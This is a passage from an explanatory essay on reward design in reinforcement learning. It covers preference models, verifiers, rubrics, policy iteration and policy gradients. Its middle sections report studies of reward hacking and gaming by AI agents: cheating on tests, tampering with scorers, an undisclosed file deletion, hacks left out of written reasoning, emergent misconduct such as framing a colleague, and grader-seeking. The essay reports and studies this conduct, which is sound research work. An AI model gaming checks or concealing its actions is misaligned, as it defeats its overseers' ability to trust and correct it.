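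Some differences between rewards that do matter can also remain hidden. Somebody who sees the robot recharge whenever its battery is low, and knows everything except the penalty for a rescue, can infer only that the penalty is at least 0.71. Watching the same owner's robot in a second office can narrow the range. If a search on a low battery there ends in a rescue with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, the penalty above which recharging is better rises to about 4.3. A robot that searches on a low battery in that office must therefore have a penalty between 0.71 and about 4.3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general which changes to a reward preserve the best policies and why data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity. Yu and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs many expert demonstrations, and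 that the rewards it infers often work poorly in unfamiliar situations.

Comparisons ask less of people than demonstrations. A person sees two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and picks the better one. A program then fits a reward to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. If R(τ) is the total reward that the program currently assigns to a trajectory, the model gives the probability that the person prefers τ₁ as

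P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

Suppose the current estimate is 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue. A day with ten cans and one rescue totals 7, and a quiet day with six cans totals 6, so the model gives the busier day a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training minimizes the sum of −log P over the choices people made. If the owner picks the quiet day, the loss is 1.31 rather than the 0.31 it would be for the busier day, and the program can reduce it by making the estimated penalty for a rescue larger.

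Only differences in R affect the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every trajectory's R. Comparisons also pass people's biases on to the reward, and Yu and colleagues warn that relying on human judgement may limit the agent to behaviour that people can understand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots more helpful, uses rewards learned from such comparisons.

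### Verifiers and rubrics

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check the result directly and set the reward. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends verifiers over learned rewards wherever they are available. A verifier gives the same output the same score every time, takes almost no computation, and computes something engineers know exactly. A learned reward is an approximation, and the policy being trained can exploit its errors.

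*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that training with a verifier raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model, from 27.7 to 40.9 on eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding. But a verifier needs something definite to check, and no program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

Rubrics extend the method to such tasks by breaking quality down into separate questions. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt comes with a list of criteria, with positive weights for good features and negative ones for faults. A language model judges whether each criterion holds, giving gₖ = 1 if it does and 0 if not. The reward is

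R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

where Σ₊ covers the good features and Σ₋ the faults. Suppose the letter should mention the person who died (weight 5) and offer practical help (weight 3), and should not give advice (weight −2). A letter that mentions the person, offers no help and gives no advice scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2, because it avoids the fault.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. Rubrics can also improve on a verifier in mathematics by penalizing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Someone still has to write the criteria, and Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) have subject experts do it in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning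 in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

The result depends on whether a judge can apply the criteria consistently. In the robot study, two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that judging how a task was done gives a noisier reward than judging whether it was done.

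### The case for the rest of the design

Designers choose the states, actions and learning rule as well as the reward, although the argument for the reward's importance treats the other three as given. Sutton and Barto call the choice of representation "more art than science". A robot whose battery gauge has failed earns less reward than one with a working gauge, and changing the reward will not make up for the missing information.

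In the most direct test, Jaswal and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and had a language model revise the observations, the reward or both. In a grid world where the agent had to put one object beside another, revising only the reward gave a success rate of 19 per cent, while revising both gave 99 per cent. In a harder world with several rooms, the rates were 1 and 85 per cent. The raw observations did not make the relations between objects explicit, and the reward could not supply that information.

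For a robot arm following a moving target, the pattern reversed. The success rate was 70 per cent when only the reward was revised, 45 per cent when both the reward and the observations were revised, and zero when only the observations were revised. Each main result comes from a single search per task, and in repeated searches on the hard grid world, only two out of five found a good design. Still, the gaps are large enough to make it hard to maintain that the reward always matters most.

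The learning rule is less generic than the Atari example suggests. *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to redesign the observations, actions, reward and algorithm settings together. On a simulated humanoid task, the score rose from 548 to 5,426, and the researchers attribute the very low starting score to unsuitable default settings. A strong algorithm can also make the choice of reward matter less. The comparison of the six reward-writing methods used a weaker algorithm on some tasks because a stronger one solved several of them under almost any reasonable reward.

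Prior training can matter even more. In the verifier experiment, the same kind of reward raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 15.8 to 27.4, slightly below where Qwen3-8B-Base, a model of about the same size, started. This is partly because a reward can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model, before any reinforcement learning, solved 32 per cent of a set of mathematics problems within 8 attempts and 49 per cent within 512. A reward for correct answers is much less sparse for such a model than for one with no prior training.

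These results show that the reward often does not determine how well an agent learns. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the reward expresses the designer's purpose. Jaswal and colleagues' program could freely revise observations and rewards only because people had already supplied a measure of success, which, like a reward, was a single number.

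## What happens when the reward is wrong

The reward an agent receives is usually a stand-in for something its designer cannot write down completely. Researchers call this stand-in the proxy reward, and they call the reward that would express everything the designer wants the true reward. Reward hacking means obtaining a high proxy reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a program in a boat-racing game that earned points at checkpoints and scored more by circling them forever than by finishing the race.

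A smaller oversight can mislead the can-collecting robot. Suppose its owner counts the cans correctly but forgets to penalize rescues, so that a rescue brings 0 instead of −3. Over a long run, three policies earn these averages per step:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, wait when low | 1 | 1 |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Always search | 1.73 | 1.33 |

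A learner that moves from waiting to recharging earns more of both the proxy reward and the true reward. If it then stops recharging and always searches, it gains 0.07 of proxy reward but loses 0.33 of true reward. The owner would be better off with a learner too weak to find that last change. More capable optimization widens the gap between the proxy and the designer's purpose whenever the highest-scoring policies are ones the designer did not anticipate. This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

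### Which proxies are safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J̃(π) for its expected proxy return. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

The robot's last two policies are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a learner that raises its proxy return can never lower its true return.

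"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. Whenever this proxy ranks one outcome above another, the higher-ranked outcome is worth at least 1 more to the owner in the attic and bedroom combined, and at most 1 less in the kitchen.

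This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so it scores lower on the proxy even though it is the better robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and an agent that may follow any policy, including random ones. Under these assumptions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the ranking, but leaving something out of the reward does not.

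The idea of the proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start. With probability λ it follows the policy that is best under both rewards, and otherwise the one that is worst under both. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, so under each reward, every other policy has the same expected return as the coin toss at some λ. Suppose this λ is 0.6 for a policy under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. Switching from that policy to the coin toss with λ = 0.5 lowers the proxy return and raises the true return, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if every policy has the same λ under both rewards, which makes the two rankings of policies identical. Skalse and colleagues use a more technical argument for policies that depend only on the current state, since these cannot depend on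 the result of an earlier coin toss.

Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic, does not help. Restricting it to a finite list of policies can help, as the version with two rewarded rooms shows.

The theorem is about what could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a learner is unlikely to reach that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked. The theorem does show that a designer can't write a reward for a narrow task and be sure, from the reward alone, that optimizing it would never conflict with anything else people value.

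*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. It starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the can-collecting robot's reference policy is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. The faulty proxy differs from the true reward only when the robot needs a rescue, which never happens under this policy, so the two rewards correlate perfectly. But the best policy for the proxy lowers the average true reward from 1.67 to 1.33.

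### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others substituted one measure for another or covered only part of the system. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

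For five of the nine proxies, optimizing the proxy led to a policy with low true reward. In four of these cases, true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size, because the larger networks learned a different kind of policy.

In one such case, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down. Because there were more cars on the highway than on the ramp, the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck.

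Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they gave agents more training, finer control or better observations instead of larger networks. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still strongly correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning.

The experiment shows that the same error in the reward can do more harm when the agent is more capable. It does not show how often designers make such errors, because the researchers deliberately chose wrong proxies. Their "true" rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, although many patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk.

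### Optimizing a learned reward too far

A reward learned from people's comparisons is also a proxy, and measuring how far one can safely optimize it would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

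They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the resulting policy had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

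R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Halving β would double both the best score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

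Noise in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors quality and noise equally, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from, for which its scores no longer track quality.

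Making the language model larger had less effect than the traffic experiment might suggest. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, and both models began with general training in language, whereas greater size gave Pan and colleagues' agents access to new kinds of policy. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

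*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning still fits, though an ordinary quadratic in d fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

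*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the mechanism. It splits the learned reward r into the true acceptability of an answer, q, and a spurious feature, s, which people's choices happened to favour:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' constant, measures how well the reward matches its purpose. If α is 0.5, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.45, while one with q = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.8. Training therefore favours the worse answer. The reward can still look accurate beforehand if good answers in the training data usually had the spurious feature too.

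### How often current models cheat

Language models now work as agents that write code, use tools and run tests, which gives them many more ways to satisfy a check without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of this behaviour in 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest scores. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, so rates can differ widely between one company's models.

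The benchmark counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on how hard investigators look. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of apparent successes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from the same benchmark. NIST cautioned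 that its figures reflected what its tools had detected and were not absolute claims about any model.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into coding tasks, so that a program can record each use of a loophole without relying on human or AI judges.

All these tests measure conduct, but they do not show that the reward used in training caused it, since an agent might cheat because it imitates human shortcuts, misreads its instructions or follows an example it has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, shows that examples alone can increase cheating. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models, 33 per cent cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. On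 a new problem with no examples in view, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so these differences came from what the agents had seen.

### What training on a faulty reward does

Tracing hacking to the reward requires comparing models trained with and without the opportunity to hack. Anthropic reported such a study of its own training environments in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) says that in Anthropic's study, models that discovered hacks on coding tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to wider misconduct emergent misalignment.

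Golechha and colleagues at the UK institute could not inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so they repeated the study with open ones. They trained four models, two from the fully public Olmo 3 series and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In control runs, they closed the loopholes and kept the rest of the training the same.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The reward was clearly a cause of the hacking, because hacking became common during training even when the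 instructions forbade it.

The evidence for wider misconduct is weaker. In the runs with invented documents where models learned to hack, average rates across the misalignment tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Rates varied widely between tests. The worst run had a rate of 65 per cent on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, but 4 per cent on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. For two models, the documents alone raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own study. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompts, three models became significantly worse and the largest became significantly better. Broader misconduct can follow learning to hack, but how often it does evidently depends on the model and the rest of its training.

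### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis told models to solve the tasks legitimately and then, in a stricter version, listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with no instruction to 8.5 per cent with the strict one. Eight models still had some successes that involved cheating, and an instruction increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Instructions are therefore worth giving, but the experiment by Golechha and colleagues suggests that they become much less effective if training keeps rewarding the forbidden behaviour.

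Catching one agent's cheat also does not always stop its teammates from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

*Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, describes a way to improve behaviour without improving the reward. During training, developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the prompt, such as asking for code that merely passes the tests. The model can then learn to hack when asked instead of learning to hack in general, and developers remove the request when the model is in use. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog cites concurrent work in which this method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The blog also reports that suitable prompts are hard to pick in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

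Other remedies limit how far the policy can move. A common one subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this gave no better gold score at a given distance than training without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Among the models Golechha and colleagues trained, those trained with a higher penalty more often used a hack without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which would make the hacking harder to notice.

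Improving the reward addresses the problem more directly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training the proxy on more preference data raised the gold score, although the proxy learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They also calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy in k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions they did not test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's feedback to correct a hand-written proxy. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, which rules out hacking in the looser sense.

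If prevention fails, one can try to detect the bad policy that results. Pan and colleagues compared each new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best score on any task was 88.9 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

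### Agents that interfere with their reward

So far the agent has exploited a faulty reward without touching the process that computes it. The boundary rule places that process outside the agent, but the agent may still be able to alter it. The can-collecting robot, for example, carries its own counter. If it could make the counter register ten cans at every step, it could leave the real cans in the office and, with γ at 0.9, get a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 by doing so forever, compared with 16.95 from a full battery under the best policy that doesn't tamper with the counter.

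Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent corrupts the reward it observes. Skalse and colleagues describe the standard model of it, the corrupt reward MDP, which Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each step has two rewards, the true one and the possibly corrupted one that the agent observes. An agent that maximizes the observed reward will choose corruption whenever that increases it. Mathematically, the observed reward plays the role of the proxy, so tampering is a special case of reward hacking.

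Tampering is hard to distinguish from ordinary hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot hand that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. The hand altered no hardware or software, but it changed what reached the evaluator. They also note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state recorded the tampering's effects. For example, the owner could set a reward of −1,000 for any state in which somebody has altered the counter. But this penalty has to reach the robot through some device, and the robot must not be able to alter that device either.

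The usual formulation thus assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward, but the equations cannot guarantee this. The assumption is harmless for a chess program, but less secure for an agent that works on the same computer as the tests that grade it. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as one kind of cheating. In a controlled study of how milder gaming could develop into tampering, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then altered their own reward function, but only in a very small share of trials.

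### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The argument about the counter assumes that the agent wants a high number, and the formulation encourages this reading by describing the agent as trying to maximize reward. But the formulation only defines which policy is best, and a trained network may pursue something else.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents will mostly not seek reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which use the reward to adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions. The reward determines how the network changes, but the network need not contain an estimate of reward or the goal of getting it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests pleasure.

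A trainer could teach a robot to clear trash by pressing a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it seems to have no reason to press the button itself, because its training hasn't strengthened decisions made to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about tidy floors would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

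Turner argues that selecting agents that obtain a lot of reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training cannot distinguish an agent that seeks reward from one that seeks the goal or red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things. Experiments with simple agents support this. In one, a program earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level during training. It learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

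Turner accepts that some systems do pursue reward. AIXI does so by definition, and value iteration will find a distant source of large reward however undesirable it is. A can-collecting robot that stores q\* and picks the action with the largest value also chooses by predicted reward. Turner replies that methods with such guarantees need the agent to explore everything, which no agent in the real world can do. That weakens the guarantees, but it does not rule out a large network learning on its own to predict reward and plan for it. Turner also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so thoughts about what the grader will reward can occur early in training, and the reward strengthens them when they lead to success.

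Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Since a model may not reveal its reasons, they changed its beliefs and watched its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders preferred a certain coding style and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two. The "grader gap" is the difference between the copies in how often they used the style:

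grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader opposes it

If a model used the style 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If it followed the leaders instead, the gap would be negative.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed near zero. In tests where finishing a task required breaking a promise or falsifying a record, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. As a check, they measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack and found a gap of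 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader, which one would not expect from Turner's example of the trash-collecting robot. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. Turner's stricter test is whether an agent reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In one example that comes close, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. A single such choice shows that a model can behave this way, but not that it does so reliably.

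High rates of cheating do not settle the dispute either. A model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without considering reward, and a model that aims only to satisfy its grader may behave perfectly while it believes the grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model would also do well on honesty tests, and that punishing its lapses might teach it only what the grader now rewards.

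## Which algorithms fit the common scheme

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto claim that almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions. They also think almost all methods use these values in a scheme called generalized policy iteration. The agent keeps a policy and an estimate of that policy's values. One process moves the estimate towards the policy's true values, while another moves the policy towards the actions that the estimate favours. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, say that generalized policy iteration describes "essentially all" model-free methods, which learn without a model of the environment.

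### Policy improvement

The scheme works because of the policy improvement theorem. Let π be the current policy and π′ another policy, both without randomness. Suppose that in every state, taking the action π′ recommends and then going back to π is at least as good as following π all along:

q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s)

Then following π′ all the time is at least as good as following π, from every state. The proof applies the assumption again at each later step:

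v_π(s) ≤ q_π(s, π′(s))

= E_π′[Rₜ₊₁ + γv_π(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

≤ E_π′[Rₜ₊₁ + γq_π(Sₜ₊₁, π′(Sₜ₊₁)) | Sₜ = s]

= E_π′[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²v_π(Sₜ₊₂) | Sₜ = s]

≤ … ≤ v_π′(s)

Each round replaces one more step of π with a step of π′. After k rounds, π appears only in the term γᵏv_π, which goes to 0 if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. In *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, Flemming (2024) complains that the textbook omits some proofs of this kind and garbles others, and supplies the missing ones.

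The greedy policy, which picks the action with the largest q_π in each state, always satisfies the assumption. If no action in any state is better than the one π already takes, then v_π(s) = maxₐ q_π(s, a) for every s. This is the Bellman optimality equation, so π is optimal. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's values exactly and switching to the greedy policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so policy iteration must end at an optimal one, as long as it changes an action only when the new one is strictly better.

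For the can-collecting robot, with γ at 0.9 and a first policy of always waiting, it takes two changes:

| Current policy | v(high) | v(low) | Greedy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 | 10 | Search when high (11 against 10) |
| Search when high, wait when low | 13.57 | 10 | Recharge when low (12.21 against 10) |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 16.95 | 15.25 | None |

Value iteration does much less evaluation between improvements, only one sweep. It took 71 sweeps to get within 0.01 of these final values. Learning methods may do even less evaluation, updating a single state after each action. The word "generalized" covers all these ways of mixing evaluation and improvement.

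A greedy change can make the policy worse when the values are estimates, but not when they are exact. If the estimated values are within ε of v\* in every state, the greedy policy's values fall short of the best by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε when γ is 0.9. Suppose the robot estimates 4 for a high battery and 3 for a low one. On a low battery, the estimated value of waiting is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, compared with 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for recharging. A robot that acts on these estimates waits forever once its battery is low, which is worth 10 instead of 15.25.

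### Two senses of "cover"

The formulation can cover an algorithm in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it covers any algorithm whose results can be scored by expected return. That includes every way of choosing actions, even tossing a coin, so it doesn't matter how the algorithm works. In the strong sense, it covers only algorithms that estimate the long-run consequences of particular states or actions and use those estimates to choose actions or change their policy. The textbook's claim about value functions requires the strong sense. Trying all six of the robot's policies and keeping the best is covered only in the weak sense.

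### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, estimates q\* directly. After each step it makes the update

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Suppose the robot's estimate for searching on a high battery is 4, and its estimates on a low battery are 1 for searching, 2 for waiting and 3 for recharging. It searches on a high battery, receives a reward of 2 and ends with a low battery. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.07. The robot's next action doesn't affect this target, but it does affect the target in a related method called SARSA. If the robot waits next, the SARSA target is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the estimate falls from 4 to 3.98.

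The strong sense covers SARSA, Q-learning and deep Q-networks. SARSA evaluates the policy the agent is following, while the maximum in Q-learning combines evaluation and improvement in one update. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of course notes from Harvard, therefore describes SARSA as a generalized version of policy iteration and Q-learning as a generalized version of value iteration. A deep Q-network uses the same target as Q-learning but stores its estimates in a neural network.

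### Policy gradients

Finding the maximum over actions is easy for a robot with three options, but hard for a robot arm that can apply any voltage to each motor. Ivanov describes policy-gradient methods as the second main direction in deep reinforcement learning, and lists their suitability for continuous actions as one of their advantages. These methods directly adjust the policy's weights θ in the direction that increases the expected return J.

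The policy gradient theorem gives that direction. In the version for a fixed starting state, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove along with one for average reward, it is

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) q_π(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the weights, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ.

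To prove it, start from v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) q_π(s, a) and apply the product rule. The weights affect q_π only through the value of the next state, so

∇v_π(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) q_π(s, a) + γE_π[∇v_π(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

This has the same form as a Bellman equation, with the first sum in place of the reward, so ∇v_π is the discounted total of those sums over all the states the agent goes on to visit, as the theorem states.

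Changing the policy also changes d(s), which measures how often the agent visits each state, but the policy gradient formula does not include the derivative of d(s). This makes the gradient practical to estimate, because the agent can average over the states it visits under its current policy.

Suppose the robot always searches on a high battery, and on a low one waits or recharges with equal probability. Under this policy, q on a low battery is 14.67 for recharging and 13.82 for waiting. Starting from a full battery, the discounted number of visits to the low state is 2.47. The return therefore rises at a rate of 2.47 × (14.67 − 13.82) ≈ 2.09 per unit of probability moved from waiting to recharging. Recharging 51 per cent of the time instead of 50 adds about 0.02 to the return.

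The agent does not know q_π. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s, puts the return that actually followed the action in its place:

θ ← θ + αγᵗGₜ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Since ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, the update divides by the action's probability. This corrects for the agent trying its favoured actions more often.

The strong sense covers REINFORCE only if a single sampled return counts as an estimate of an action's value. The return Gₜ equals q_π on average, but the agent uses each return once and then discards it. It could also credit every action with the whole episode's return, including rewards from before the action, and the average update would be the same because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The policy gradient theorem shows that action values determine the direction of the update, but an algorithm can follow that direction without learning those values.

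### Actor–critic methods and PPO

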